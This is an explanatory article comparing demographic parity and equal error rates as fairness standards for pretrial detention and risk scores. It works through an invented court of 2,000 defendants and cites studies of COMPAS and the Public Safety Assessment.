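# Demographic parity and equal error rates in decisions about people, such as recidivism prediction

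## Decisions, mistakes and base rates

Demographic parity and equal error rates are two statistical standards for judging whether a decision-maker treats groups, usually racial groups or the sexes, fairly. Demographic parity holds if decisions go against each group equally often, for example if a court jails 20% of Black defendants and 20% of white defendants while they await trial. Equal error rates hold if the court wrongly jails the same share of each group's harmless defendants and wrongly releases the same share of each group's dangerous ones. When the groups' recorded rates of reoffending differ, a court can almost never meet every reasonable fairness standard at once, so people still argue about which one matters.

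Demographic parity and equal error rates also apply to lending, hiring and medical screening, but the debate has been most heated in criminal justice, especially since a public dispute in 2016 over COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk of reoffending. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, trace statistical prediction in criminal justice to parole decisions in the 1920s. According to Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, American courts now use pretrial risk tools on more than a million defendants a year. Most of these tools add up points for a few facts in the defendant's file, such as age, pending charges and earlier convictions, to produce a score. The judge still decides, and both standards apply equally well to decisions made without a score.

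### A decision made before the outcome

After an arrest, a judge must choose between releasing the defendant until trial and keeping him in jail. In *Validation and Predictive Bias Testing of the Public Safety Assessment*, DeMichele, Tueller and colleagues (2023) studied 6,437 felony bookings from 2017 and 2018 in Pierce County, Washington. In 36% of them, the defendant stayed in jail until the case ended, for an average of 112 days. Defendants whom the court released had spent an average of 10 days in jail.

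A judge deciding whether to release a defendant wants to know whether that person would commit a crime if released. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, set up the problem in a way that most of the literature shares. Let *x* be everything the judge can see about a defendant, and let *y* be 1 if the defendant would reoffend on release and 0 if not. The decision can depend only on *x*, because *y* lies in the future. At most, *x* gives the judge a probability, Pr(*y* = 1 | *x*), which is the defendant's risk. Two people with the same *x* have the same risk, but one may reoffend while the other does not. So even a court with perfect estimates of risk will make mistakes, unless *x* completely determines *y*.

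Two possible decisions and two possible outcomes make four cells:

| | Would reoffend | Would not reoffend |
|---|---|---|
| **Detained** | True positive | False positive |
| **Released** | False negative | True negative |

"Positive" is used here as in medical testing, where a positive result is bad news. A positive decision means that the court flags the person as high risk or detains him. In writing on loans or jobs, the positive decision is often the welcome one, which swaps every label in the table. Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2017) point out in *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* that the designation is arbitrary. A false positive is a person the court detained who would not have reoffended if released, and a false negative is a person the court released who then reoffended.

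Nobody can fill in the top row of this table from observation, because once a judge detains someone, whether that person would have reoffended stays unknown. DeMichele and colleagues therefore had to drop all 2,326 detained defendants before checking the tool's predictions, which left 4,111 released ones. Pollanen notes that judges tend to detain the defendants who look most dangerous, so the reoffending rate among those released plausibly understates the rate if everyone were released. An invented population avoids this problem because its author can stipulate what each person would do.

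### An invented population of 2,000 defendants

Suppose a court deals with 2,000 defendants, 1,000 from group A and 1,000 from group B. A risk score sorts them into high, medium and low bands. If released, 80% of the people in the high band would reoffend, compared with 40% in the medium band and 10% in the low band.

| Band | A: defendants | A: would reoffend | B: defendants | B: would reoffend |
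|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (80%) | 375 | 300 | 125 | 100 |
| Medium (40%) | 125 | 50 | 375 | 150 |
| Low (10%) | 500 | 50 | 500 | 50 |
| All | 1,000 | 400 | 1,000 | 300 |

The base rate is the share of a group that has the outcome in question, here 40% in group A and 30% in group B. Real base rates depend heavily on which outcome one counts. In Pierce County, police rearrested 29.3% of the released defendants before their cases ended, but only 8.3% for a violent crime. Pollanen puts the usual pretrial figure for violent felonies alone at 2–5%. Researchers also nearly always count arrests rather than crimes.

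Whether base rates differ between groups also depends on the place. In Pierce County, the rates of new arrest were nearly equal, at 29.3% for white defendants and 29.4% for people of color. In Fulton County, Georgia, men had significantly higher rates than women, and non-white defendants had significantly higher rates than white defendants, according to *PSA Research*. This digest of studies comes from APPR, an initiative that supports courts in using the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), the tool tested in Pierce County. In Broward County, Florida, the gap was larger than in the invented example. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) reports that 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants there reoffended within two years.

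The invented score is calibrated, meaning that people with the same score reoffend equally often whatever their group. A defendant in the high band has an 80% chance of reoffending whether he comes from group A or group B, so a judge can interpret "high" the same way for both. Calibration does not limit how many members of each group fall in each band, so the score is still calibrated even though group A has three times as many people in the high band as group B.

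Real scores separate people less sharply than this example, which uses an 80% band to keep the arithmetic simple. Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg (2025), in *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment*, followed 10,872 felony cases in New Mexico, where judges see PSA scores from 1 to 6. New arrests or charges rose steadily from 8% at a score of 1 to about 40% at a score of 6. The corresponding rise was from 19% to 45% in Pierce County and, by APPR's summary, from 9% to 53% in New Jersey. So about half or more of the people in these top bands had no new arrest or charge.

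### One threshold for everybody

To act on risk scores, a court needs a threshold, the risk above which it flags or detains a person. Corbett-Davies and Goel derive the threshold by weighing the harm of detaining someone against the harm of releasing them. Let *c* be the harm of detaining one person and *b* the benefit of preventing one crime. Detaining someone whose risk is *r* does harm *c* for certain and brings benefit *b* with probability *r*, so it is worth doing when *rb* exceeds *c*, that is, when *r* is greater than *c*/*b*. If *b* is twice *c*, the threshold is 50%, and if *b* is four times *c*, it is 25%. The derivation assumes that detention does the same harm whoever is detained, and that a crime does the same harm whoever commits it. Both assumptions are open to dispute.

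Say the court settles on 50% and applies it to all 2,000 people without looking at their group. It then detains everyone in the high band and releases everyone else. (Any threshold between 40% and 80% would pick out the same people.)

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Detained, would reoffend (true positives) | 300 | 100 |
| Detained, would not reoffend (false positives) | 75 | 25 |
| Released, would reoffend (false negatives) | 100 | 200 |
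| Released, would not reoffend (true negatives) | 525 | 675 |
| Selection rate | 37.5% | 12.5% |
| False positive rate | 12.5% | 3.6% |
| False negative rate | 25% | 67% |
| Predictive value | 80% | 80% |

The selection rate is the share of a group that the court detains, which is 375 of 1,000 in A and 125 of 1,000 in B. Demographic parity would require equal selection rates, but A's is three times B's.

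The false positive rate is the share of people detained among those who would not reoffend. The court detains 75 of the 600 such people in group A (12.5%) and 25 of the 700 in group B (3.6%). The false negative rate is the share of people released among those who would reoffend, which is 100 of 400 in A (25%) and 200 of 300 in B (67%). Some papers instead report the true positive rate, the share of people detained among those who would reoffend. It is one minus the false negative rate, so 75% in A and 33% in B. Equal error rates would require both the false positive rate and the false negative rate to match across the groups, and here neither does.

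Predictive value is the share of detained people who would have reoffended. It is 80% in both groups (300 of 375 in A and 100 of 125 in B). It is easy to confuse with the error rates because they all count the same mistakes but divide by different totals. The 75 people wrongly detained in group A are 20% of everyone detained there, but 12.5% of everyone there who would not have reoffended. A judge who has just read a flag cares about the first percentage because it describes how far to trust the flag. A defendant who knows he will not reoffend has more reason to care about the second, which is his chance of being detained anyway.

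The predictive values match here because everyone detained comes from a single band of a calibrated score. Chouldechova observes that a calibrated score can still have unequal predictive values at a given threshold. If the invented court lowered its threshold to 25%, it would detain the medium band too. Of the 500 people it then held in group A, 350 (70%) would have reoffended, compared with 250 of the 500 (50%) in group B. The rate is lower in group B because most of the people detained there come from the medium band.

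An 80% predictive value is also high by the standards of real courts, particularly for predictions of violence. Pollanen examined the COMPAS flag for violent reoffending in Broward County, which caught 39.6% of those who went on to reoffend violently and wrongly flagged 9.2% of those who did not. Since 17.3% of defendants reoffended violently, 47% of those flagged did so. If the flag had the same error rates in a place where the base rate was 3%, 30 of every 1,000 defendants would reoffend violently. The flag would catch about 12 of them and wrongly flag about 89 of the other 970, so only about 12% of those flagged would reoffend violently. When error rates stay the same, the share of flags that are wrong rises as the outcome becomes rarer.

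Berk and colleagues make a similar point with invented parolees of both sexes. Of 1,000 women, 500 fail on parole and 500 succeed, and an algorithm wrongly classifies 40% of each group. For the men, they double only the number who fail, so 1,000 fail and 500 succeed. The error rates stay at 40% for both sexes. But 60% of the women predicted to fail do fail, compared with 75% of the men, so a prediction of failure is less reliable for a woman. In the court with groups A and B, by contrast, the flag is equally reliable for both groups but the error rates differ.

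The same thing happens with real defendants. Corbett-Davies and colleagues used the records of 3,377 Black and white defendants in Broward County to build their own model of the risk of violent reoffending, without using race. They then worked out whom a court would detain if it used a single threshold to detain the riskiest 30%. It would detain 40% of the Black defendants and 18% of the white ones. Among defendants who did not go on to commit a violent crime, it would detain 32% of the Black defendants and 14% of the white ones.

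The gap also occurs with a continuous score, not just when people are sorted into three crude bands. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) simulates a continuous score that is calibrated by construction and separates reoffenders from the rest equally well in two groups, with base rates of 50% and 30%. The gap remains at every threshold.

In the invented court, a defendant who would not reoffend is three and a half times as likely to be jailed if he is from group A as if he is from group B, and a defendant who would reoffend is more than twice as likely to go free if he is from group B. Yet the court used the same score and threshold for everyone, the score was accurate for both groups, and the court did not consider group membership. Did it treat the two groups unfairly, and if so, what should it have done differently?

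## Demographic parity: equal selection rates

Under demographic parity, the hypothetical court treated group A unfairly because it detained 37.5% of group A and only 12.5% of group B. This holds even though the score was accurate and the court applied the same threshold to everyone.

To state the standard formally, let *D* be 1 if the court detains a defendant and 0 if it releases him. Demographic parity holds when

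Pr(*D* = 1 | group A) = Pr(*D* = 1 | group B).

Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, define demographic parity as statistical independence between the decision and the group. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) point out in *Fairness Through Awareness* that under parity, learning that the court detained someone gives no clue to their group. In the invented court it gives a strong clue, because group A makes up half of the defendants but 75% of the people detained (375 of 500).

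Real selection rates are almost never exactly equal, so researchers measure how far apart they are. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, describe two common measures. The Calders-Verwer gap is the difference between the two rates, which is 25 percentage points in the invented court. The other measure is the ratio of the rates, which is one third for the court's detentions. American employment regulators use a ratio of four fifths as a rule of thumb for hiring. The gap is the same whether one counts detentions or releases, but the ratio changes. The court releases 62.5% of group A and 87.5% of group B, a ratio of 0.71, which makes the disparity look much smaller than the detention ratio does.

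Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, calculated the ratio for COMPAS scores, counting a score of 6 or more out of 10 as high risk. Black defendants were 2.07 times as likely as others to be rated high risk. When they trained an ordinary statistical model on the same data, the ratio for its predictions was 2.66.

### Equal rates among comparable people

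A defender of the court could reply that the groups differ in ways a judge may properly consider. Conditional demographic parity builds this reply into the standard. It requires equal selection rates only among people who share certain legitimate characteristics, such as defendants with the same number of prior convictions. If ℓ(*x*) stands for the legitimate facts in a defendant's file, the condition is

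Pr(*D* = 1 | ℓ(*x*), group A) = Pr(*D* = 1 | ℓ(*x*), group B).

Whether a decision satisfies conditional parity then depends largely on which factors count as legitimate. If the risk band counts, the invented court satisfies conditional parity, because it detained everyone in the high band and nobody else, whatever their group. It still fails ordinary parity, because the groups' overall detention rates differ by 25 percentage points. *The Fairness-Accuracy Pareto Front* (2020) describes a similar case from university admissions, where comparing men and women across the whole university can lead to radically different conclusions from comparing them within each department.

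*Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) shows that the meaning of conditional parity depends on which facts count as legitimate. It amounts to ignoring group if every fact except group membership is legitimate, and to equal error rates if the only legitimate fact is whether the person would reoffend. When Corbett-Davies and colleagues tested conditional parity in Broward County, they accepted only prior convictions as legitimate, sorted into four bins (none, 1–2, 3–4, and 5 or more). They note that this choice strongly affects the results, and that it is hard to find legitimate factors that do not correlate with race. If police and courts have been harsher on one group in the past, that group will have more convictions, and a court that conditions on convictions will carry that difference into its own decisions.

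### Doing without outcomes

Checking demographic parity requires knowing the decision made about each person and that person's group, but not who would have reoffended. This is a large practical advantage in criminal justice, where the outcome is missing for everyone the court detains. The Pierce County researchers could test the tool's predictions only on released defendants, but they could have compared detention rates across all bookings, and done so on the day of the decision instead of after the cases had closed.

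Demographic parity also appeals to people who have outcome data but distrust it. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* gives two reasons for judging decisions without looking at outcomes. First, the people affected may prefer the same decision whatever they would go on to do. Nearly every defendant, for example, would rather be released. Second, officials may measure the outcome less accurately for one group than for another. If police catch a larger share of one group's offenders, this distorts error rates calculated from arrests but not selection rates.

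*Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) describes how Dutch institutions use demographic parity. It cites a 2024 report on whether students who received government grants were eligible for them, and a 2025 study of the overrepresentation of minorities in Dutch criminal justice. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights also asks organisations to compare selection rates across groups when they use profiles to choose people for closer investigation.

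In practice the Dutch institutions compare a group's share of the people selected with its share of the population, and Bargh and colleagues prove that this is the same test as comparing selection rates. The test requires choosing a population, and parity among defendants does not correct for whom the police arrest. Suppose group A made up half of a town's defendants but only a fifth of its residents. A court that detained the same share of defendants from each group would satisfy parity, yet a resident from group A would be four times as likely to be jailed as one from group B.

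### Making a rule satisfy parity

Suppose a court has to detain the same fraction of each group and wants to prevent as much crime as it can. If it is holding someone with a 30% risk while releasing someone from the same group with a 60% risk, it can prevent more crime by swapping them, and the selection rates stay the same. Once no such swap is left, the court is detaining the riskiest people in each group, in effect using a separate risk threshold for each. Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that this is the best rule that satisfies parity, assuming that risk varies smoothly and people do not bunch at one value.

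A court can reach the same result by converting scores into ranks within each group and then applying a single threshold to the ranks. Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014) developed a method of this kind, which they call repair, in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*. In their invented example, women's test scores average 550 points with a standard deviation of 100, and men's average 400 with a standard deviation of 50. After repair, both groups have an average of 475 and a standard deviation of 75, halfway between the original values. A man with 500 points and a woman with 750 are both two standard deviations above their group's average, so both receive 625. Ranks within each group do not change.

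Feldman and colleagues also allow a partial repair, which moves each group's scores only part of the way to the common scale. A half repair would give the man 562.5 points and the woman 687.5, narrowing but not closing the gap in selection rates. They compare their method to a Texas rule under which the state university admits the top ten percent of every high school class, so students compete with their classmates rather than the whole state.

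Their method repairs each input, such as a test score, separately. Corbett-Davies and colleagues point out that it yields the best parity rule only if one applies it to the final risk score instead. A model that combines separately repaired inputs may no longer rank the members of a group by their actual risk.

### The same 500 detentions, split evenly

In the invented court, each group has 1,000 defendants, so parity with 500 detentions means detaining 250 from each. In group A, the court chooses all 250 by lot from the 375 people in the high band, because the score does not distinguish between them. In group B, the court detains all 125 people in the high band and draws another 125 from the medium band. The average results are as follows.

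| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Detained, would reoffend (true positives) | 200 | 150 |
| Detained, would not reoffend (false positives) | 50 | 100 |
| Released, would reoffend (false negatives) | 200 | 150 |
| Released, would not reoffend (true negatives) | 550 | 600 |
| Selection rate | 25% | 25% |
| False positive rate | 8.3% | 14.3% |
| False negative rate | 50% | 50% |
| Predictive value | 80% | 60% |

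The false positive rate is now higher in group B. Under the single threshold it was higher in group A, where 12.5% of harmless defendants were jailed, compared with 3.6% in group B. The false negative rates are equal only because of the numbers chosen for the example. A flag is also weaker evidence of risk in group B than it was before, because half of the people detained there now come from the medium band.

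Of the 500 people detained, 350 would have reoffended, compared with 400 under the single threshold. Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated that the same change of rule in Broward County would increase violent crime by released defendants by 9%. The new rule also fails conditional parity by risk band. In the high band, all group B defendants are detained, but group A defendants have a one in three chance of release. In the medium band, group B defendants have a one in three chance of detention, and no group A defendants are detained.

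The figure of 500 is an assumption about how many places the jail has. Parity would also permit the court to detain 125 people from each group, or 375, or nobody. How many it should detain depends on the threshold *c*/*b*, the harm of a detention divided by the benefit of preventing a crime. Because the groups are the same size, a court bound by parity has to add detainees in pairs, one from each group, so it should compare each pair's average risk with the threshold. The first 125 pairs each contain two high-band people and have an average risk of 80%. The next 250 pairs each contain a high-band person from group A and a medium-band person from group B, and have an average risk of 60%.

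With a threshold of 50%, the court should therefore detain 375 people from each group, or 750 in all. With a threshold of 70%, it should detain 125 from each, or 250 in all. Without the parity requirement, it would detain the same 500 people at either threshold. So parity can mean more jail for group B or less for group A, and people who support it to reduce detention may get more detention instead.

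### Building parity into the score

The methods so far leave the risk score alone and adjust what the court does with it. Agarwal and colleagues build demographic parity into the model's training. Training normally looks for the rule that makes the fewest errors on past cases. Their algorithm also adds a penalty for each person flagged, which depends on the person's group. If the current rule flags group A too often, the algorithm raises the penalty for group A, lowers it for group B, and fits a new rule. It repeats this many times and keeps a mixture of the fitted rules, drawing one at random for each decision. Agarwal and colleagues prove that this mixture approaches the most accurate rule that satisfies the constraint within the family of models in use.

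The user can also permit a small gap between groups. AIF360, a fairness software toolkit, includes a version of the method. In that version, according to *BiMi Sheets* (2025), the gap can be up to twice the bound the user enters.

This approach is attractive where using race or sex openly might be unlawful, because the model uses people's group only during training. Lipton and colleagues argue that this advantage is largely an illusion. If other facts in the file reveal group membership completely, the model can infer it and in effect apply separate thresholds. If they reveal it only partly, the model favours people who resemble the disadvantaged group.

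Lipton and colleagues simulate hiring data in which employers hire on work experience alone, women have less of it on average, and women tend to have longer hair. A model trained to equalise hiring rates learns to reward long hair. It rejects some short-haired women whom an unconstrained model would have hired, and hires some long-haired men instead. Lipton and colleagues also prove that, for any given pair of selection rates, open group-specific thresholds are at least as accurate as a rule that does not take group membership as an input. These thresholds also preserve the order of risk within each group. If a court pursues parity, open thresholds are therefore the better method, except perhaps legally.

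The COMPAS experiment by Cofone and Khern-am-nuai shows another way constrained training can go wrong. They searched a series of models until they found one with almost equal selection rates. Its accuracy was 31% lower than the standard model's for Black defendants and 4.5% lower for everyone else. Among Black defendants, one kind of error fell from 63 cases to 2, while the other rose from 107 to 250.

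Their article is inconsistent about which error it calls positive, but they interpret the change as fewer harmless people flagged and more reoffenders missed. A model that flags hardly anybody would produce that pattern and also satisfy parity, since two selection rates near zero are nearly equal. If that is what happened, a parity rule with sensible thresholds would probably lose less accuracy. They themselves object to the accuracy measure because it equates rearrest with reoffending.

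### A perfect predictor would fail

Suppose the invented court knew who would reoffend and jailed only those people. It would jail 400 people from group A and 300 from group B, so its selection rates would be 40% and 30%, and it would fail demographic parity. Wu, Blume and Yeung (2025) point out in *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* that an error-free classifier violates parity whenever base rates differ. To satisfy parity, this court would have to make at least 100 mistakes on purpose. It could release 100 people from group A who would reoffend, jail 100 people from group B who would not, or do some of each. Bargh and colleagues cite a proof by Han Zhao and Geoffrey Gordon that any rule that satisfies parity must make large errors in at least one group when base rates differ.

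*Fairness in Machine Learning with Tractable Models* (2019) argues that, because men and women reoffend at such different rates, a system that had to predict future crime equally often for both would unfairly penalise women. It would have to flag women who pose little danger or ignore men who pose a lot.

Defenders of parity can answer that no court has a perfect predictor, and that a predictor called "perfect" in practice only matches the records. Feldman and colleagues argue more generally that a loss of accuracy may be desirable if the accuracy came from reproducing past discrimination. This reply depends on evidence that the records are wrong. Someone who believes that the recorded gap between two groups mostly reflects policing can reasonably dismiss the objection, but not someone who believes that the gap is real, as most people probably do about the gap in violent crime between men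 and women.

### Choosing carelessly within a group

Dwork and colleagues argue that a decision-maker can satisfy parity and still treat individuals in a blatantly unfair way. In one of their examples, an organisation deliberately picks unqualified members of a minority so that their failure will justify discrimination later. In another, the unfairness is unintentional. The most talented students in the minority go into engineering and the most talented in the majority go into finance, so an employer who hires only from finance misses the most talented minority students, even if the hiring rates are equal. They also note that parity for a group does not guarantee parity for its subgroups. For example, a court could detain Black and white defendants at the same rate overall while detaining young Black men far more often than young white men.

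Demographic parity allows a court to select people carefully in one group and at random in another. Suppose the invented court detains the riskiest 250 people from group A and a random 250 from group B. This satisfies parity exactly, but only 75 of the 250 people from group B would have reoffended. The court has therefore detained 175 people from group B who would not have reoffended, a false positive rate of 25%, and released three quarters of the group's reoffenders. Agarwal and colleagues cite this flaw as a reason to prefer equal error rates, because a rule can satisfy parity by predicting accurately for the larger group and guessing at random for the smaller one.

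This is a good argument against treating parity as proof of fairness, but a weaker one against making parity one requirement among several, because a court can satisfy parity by carefully selecting the riskiest people from each group at the same rate.

Dwork and colleagues offer a way to combine parity with fair treatment of individuals. Their basic principle is that similar people should receive similar treatment, with similarity defined by a public measure of distance agreed for the task. If two defendants are 0.1 apart on a scale from 0 to 1, their chances of detention may differ by at most 10 percentage points. This principle does not lead to parity when the groups are very different. Dwork and colleagues therefore match each member of one group to members of the other, keeping the total distance between matched people as small as possible, and give that member the average treatment of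 the matches. Parity then holds within a small tolerance, and people in the same group still receive similar treatment. Similar people in different groups may be treated differently, and the method limits only the average size of that difference.

Some such sacrifice seems hard to avoid. *On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness* (2024) proves, under stated assumptions, that the most accurate predictor satisfying parity breaks the rule of similar treatment, even if the difference in treatment between two people can be as large as any fixed multiple of the distance between them. One assumption is that the original predictor does not already satisfy parity, since otherwise there would be no need to enforce it.

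Dwork and colleagues suggest that the measure of distance between people may be wrong. On one view of affirmative action, people with fewer opportunities have potential that the usual measures miss, so the strongest members of each group really are alike. This view is easier to accept for university applicants than for defendants. Applying it in court would require the factual claim that a group's records overstate its members' real risk.

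### Whether it suits courts at all

Chouldechova considers parity well suited to employment and admissions, where an institution may want, or be legally required, to select people from different groups at equal rates. For predicting reoffending she calls it "a difficult criterion to motivate" and sets it aside without explaining why. Her reason is probably the kind of swap seen in the invented court, where parity sends 125 people from group B to jail in place of 125 people from group A who are twice as likely to reoffend. A court that detains for parity jails some people who would otherwise have gone home, which is a more serious harm than being turned down for a job.

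Still, the two reasons in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* both apply to courts. Detention harms nearly everyone who undergoes it, and arrests are a doubtful measure of crime. These reasons give a court good grounds for monitoring its detention rates and asking for an explanation when they differ between groups, but much weaker grounds for adjusting individual decisions until the rates match, unless it also has evidence that the records are wrong and by roughly how much.

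Bargh and colleagues come to a similar view of Dutch practice. In an invented example, a bank preselects 30% of younger and 30% of older mortgage applicants, although only 10% of the younger ones would repay on time, compared with a third of the older ones. The bank preselects 70% of the good payers in each group, but it also preselects 26% of the bad payers among the younger applicants and only 10% among the older ones. An auditor who looked only at selection rates would find nothing wrong. Such an auditor could also make the opposite mistake and fault a system for unequal selection rates when its error rates are equal.

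Bargh and colleagues therefore advise anyone who relies on parity to check first whether base rates differ between the groups. When equal error rates are what matter, as in their example of judicial decisions, they consider parity irrelevant and would treat findings based on it with caution. But checking base rates requires outcome data, and people often turn to parity because they lack that data or don't trust it. Bargh and colleagues accept that true outcomes may be unavailable and suggest that researchers at least estimate whether base rates are likely to differ. A court would have to base that estimate on the defendants it released, whose records are weak evidence about the ones it kept in jail.

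## Equal error rates: equal chances of being misjudged

Equal error rates avoid the objection that a perfect predictor would fail, because they compare only people who would go on to do the same thing. Among defendants who would not reoffend, the court must detain the same share of each group, and likewise among defendants who would. With *D* for the decision and *y* for the outcome, the two conditions are

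Pr(*D* = 1 | *y* = 0, group A) = Pr(*D* = 1 | *y* = 0, group B)

Pr(*D* = 1 | *y* = 1, group A) = Pr(*D* = 1 | *y* = 1, group B).

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed this standard in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* under the name equalized odds. It requires the groups to have equal false positive rates and equal true positive rates. Equal true positive rates also mean equal false negative rates. A court with a perfect predictor would satisfy both conditions because it would make no mistakes in either group. The invented court, which uses a single threshold, satisfies neither.

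### Which mistake to equalise

A decision-maker may care about only one of the two conditions. Corbett-Davies and colleagues use the name "predictive equality" for equal false positive rates alone. In a bail court, predictive equality means that defendants who would not reoffend run the same risk of jail whatever their group. Equal true positive rates concern the opposite mistake, releasing someone who then commits a crime, which harms the victim rather than the defendant. Corbett-Davies and Goel cite evidence that most violent crime happens within racial groups, so a court that misses a larger share of one group's reoffenders probably leaves that group's other members less safe.

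Hardt and colleagues call equal true positive rates "equal opportunity". They have loans in mind, where the positive decision is the welcome one, and their rule requires that among people who would repay, the same share of each group gets a loan. Here the positive decision is the unwelcome one, so the mistakes correspond as follows.

| | Bail court | Lender |
|---|---|---|
| False positive | Jails someone who would not reoffend | Refuses someone who would repay |
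| False negative | Releases someone who reoffends | Lends to someone who defaults |

Equal opportunity in lending protects people who would have repaid, just as predictive equality in court protects people who would not have reoffended. Applying "equal true positive rates" from lending to bail without swapping the labels would instead require catching reoffenders at equal rates across groups. Corbett-Davies and colleagues describe equal opportunity as equal true positive rates, while Corbett-Davies and Goel describe it as equal false positive rates.

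Unlike demographic parity, both versions need outcome data. No court can observe the false positive rate of its own detentions, because it cannot see what detained defendants would have done if released. Judges release many people whom a risk tool flags, so researchers can calculate the flag's error rates, but only for the people released. Lenders have the same problem with the applicants they refuse.

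### Finding a pair of rates that both groups can reach

Hardt and colleagues keep the score unchanged and change only the decisions based on it. To build the new decision rule, they need data on scores, outcomes and group membership together. Once they have the rule, each decision requires only the person's score and group. In the invented court, their method works like this.

The court first works out the pair of rates that each possible threshold produces in each group.

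| Court detains | A: false positive rate | A: true positive rate | B: false positive rate | B: true positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| High band | 12.5% | 75% | 3.6% | 33.3% |
| High and medium bands | 25% | 87.5% | 35.7% | 83.3% |
| Everyone | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Plotting these pairs with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical axis gives an ROC curve for each group. The closer a group's curve comes to the top left corner, the better the score separates that group's reoffenders from the rest.

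The court can also reach pairs that lie between the points. If it tosses a coin for each person in group A's high band and detains only those who get heads, both rates halve, to 6.25% and 37.5%. By changing the odds, it can reach any pair on the straight line between two points. It can also make less accurate decisions than the score allows, down to the diagonal where the two rates are equal, which is the result of detaining people entirely by lot. The court can therefore reach any pair between the diagonal and the curve.

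Next, the court looks for pairs of rates that lie in both groups' areas. The curves cross at a false positive rate of 6.25% and a true positive rate of 37.5%. The court reaches this point in group A with the coin toss, and in group B by detaining everyone in the high band and one in twelve people in the medium band. At this point the court uses the score as well as it can in both groups, but it detains only about 344 people.

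Finally, the court picks the pair of rates in the overlap that does the least total harm through its mistakes. Beyond the crossing point, the score works less well for group B, so group B's curve sets the limit. If the court fills 500 places, the best common pair is a false positive rate of 12.8% and a true positive rate of 47.7%. In group A, the court could use the score to catch 75% of reoffenders at that false positive rate, so it has to deliberately make worse decisions than the score allows. It could jail 209 people from the high band and 58 from the medium band while sending 166 high-band people home.

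The lotteries in this example are needed partly because the score has only three bands. With a continuous score, one threshold per group is enough to equalise either error rate alone. One threshold per group can equalise both rates only where the groups' ROC curves cross, which may be at a point with poor error rates, or only at the ends, where everyone or no one gets the positive decision. Hardt and colleagues therefore use two thresholds for a group where necessary. Everyone above the upper threshold gets the positive decision, no one below the lower one does, and a lottery decides for those in between.

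They tested their rules on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with race as the group. Defaulting meant falling at least 90 days behind on any account in the following 18 to 24 months. They assumed a lender would profit only from people with at least an 82% chance of not defaulting. With one score threshold for every race, the lender kept 99.3% of the maximum profit, but Black applicants who would have repaid were much less likely to qualify than other applicants who would have repaid. Equal opportunity kept 92.8% of the profit, equalized odds 80.2% and demographic parity 69.8%. Equalized odds reduced profit more than equal opportunity because the score predicted best for white applicants, and the lender had to give up that extra accuracy.

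### Equal rates with 500 detentions

Now suppose the invented court still has 500 places but wants to equalise only false positive rates. From group A, it detains 300 people chosen by lot from the 375 in the high band, and 60 of them would not have reoffended. From group B, it detains all 125 people in the high band and 75 from the medium band, and 70 of these 200 would not have reoffended. Group A contains 600 people who would not reoffend and group B contains 700, so both false positive rates are 10%. The court detains 30% of group A and 20% of group B, so it still fails demographic parity, though by less than before.

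| Rule | Detained, A and B | False positive rate, A and B | False negative rate, A and B | Detained who would reoffend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | 375 and 125 | 12.5% and 3.6% | 25% and 67% | 400 |
| Equal false positive rates | 300 and 200 | 10% and 10% | 40% and 57% | 370 |
| Equal false negative rates | 250 and 250 | 8.3% and 14.3% | 50% and 50% | 350 |
| Equalized odds | 267 and 233 | 12.8% and 12.8% | 52% and 52% | 334 |

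The third row is also the demographic parity rule. With equal false positive rates, 15 fewer harmless people in group A and 45 more in group B are jailed than with the single threshold. The total number of harmless people in jail rises from 100 to 130.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that group-specific thresholds are the best way to equalise false positive rates, again assuming that risk varies smoothly. Suppose a court is detaining 100 people from one group with a 40% risk of reoffending while releasing many others from that group with an 80% risk. Of those 100, 60 would not reoffend. The court could release all 100 and instead detain 300 of the riskier people, of whom 60 would also not reoffend. The false positive rate would stay the same, but the court would detain 240 people who would reoffend instead of 40. It can keep making such exchanges until it detains everyone above some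 threshold in each group.

Starting from a 25% threshold on the Broward County data, Corbett-Davies and Goel found that equalizing false positive rates would require a threshold of 17% for one group and 31% for the other. They assign the lower threshold to Black defendants, but this must be a mistake, because they then say that the threshold would be too strict for white defendants and too lenient for Black defendants.

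### Why unequal error rates need not mean unequal treatment

In 2016, ProPublica complained that COMPAS wrongly flagged Black defendants more often than white ones. Corbett-Davies, Goel and their co-authors have since argued that such a gap is poor evidence of unfair treatment, because of a problem called infra-marginality.

*The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) illustrates the problem with police searches. Suppose white drivers come in two types that officers can easily tell apart, one with a 1% chance of carrying contraband and one with a 75% chance. Black drivers also come in two types, with chances of 1% and 50%. Officers search everybody whose chance is at least 10%, so 75% of their searches of white drivers succeed and 50% of their searches of Black drivers do. The success rates differ because the searched white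 drivers are more likely to carry contraband, but someone who saw only those rates would conclude that officers search Black drivers on weaker suspicion. Economists call the people right at the threshold the margin, and a statistic that averages over people well beyond it is infra-marginal. The success rates are infra-marginal because every searched driver is far above the 10% threshold. Tests of judges have the same problem.

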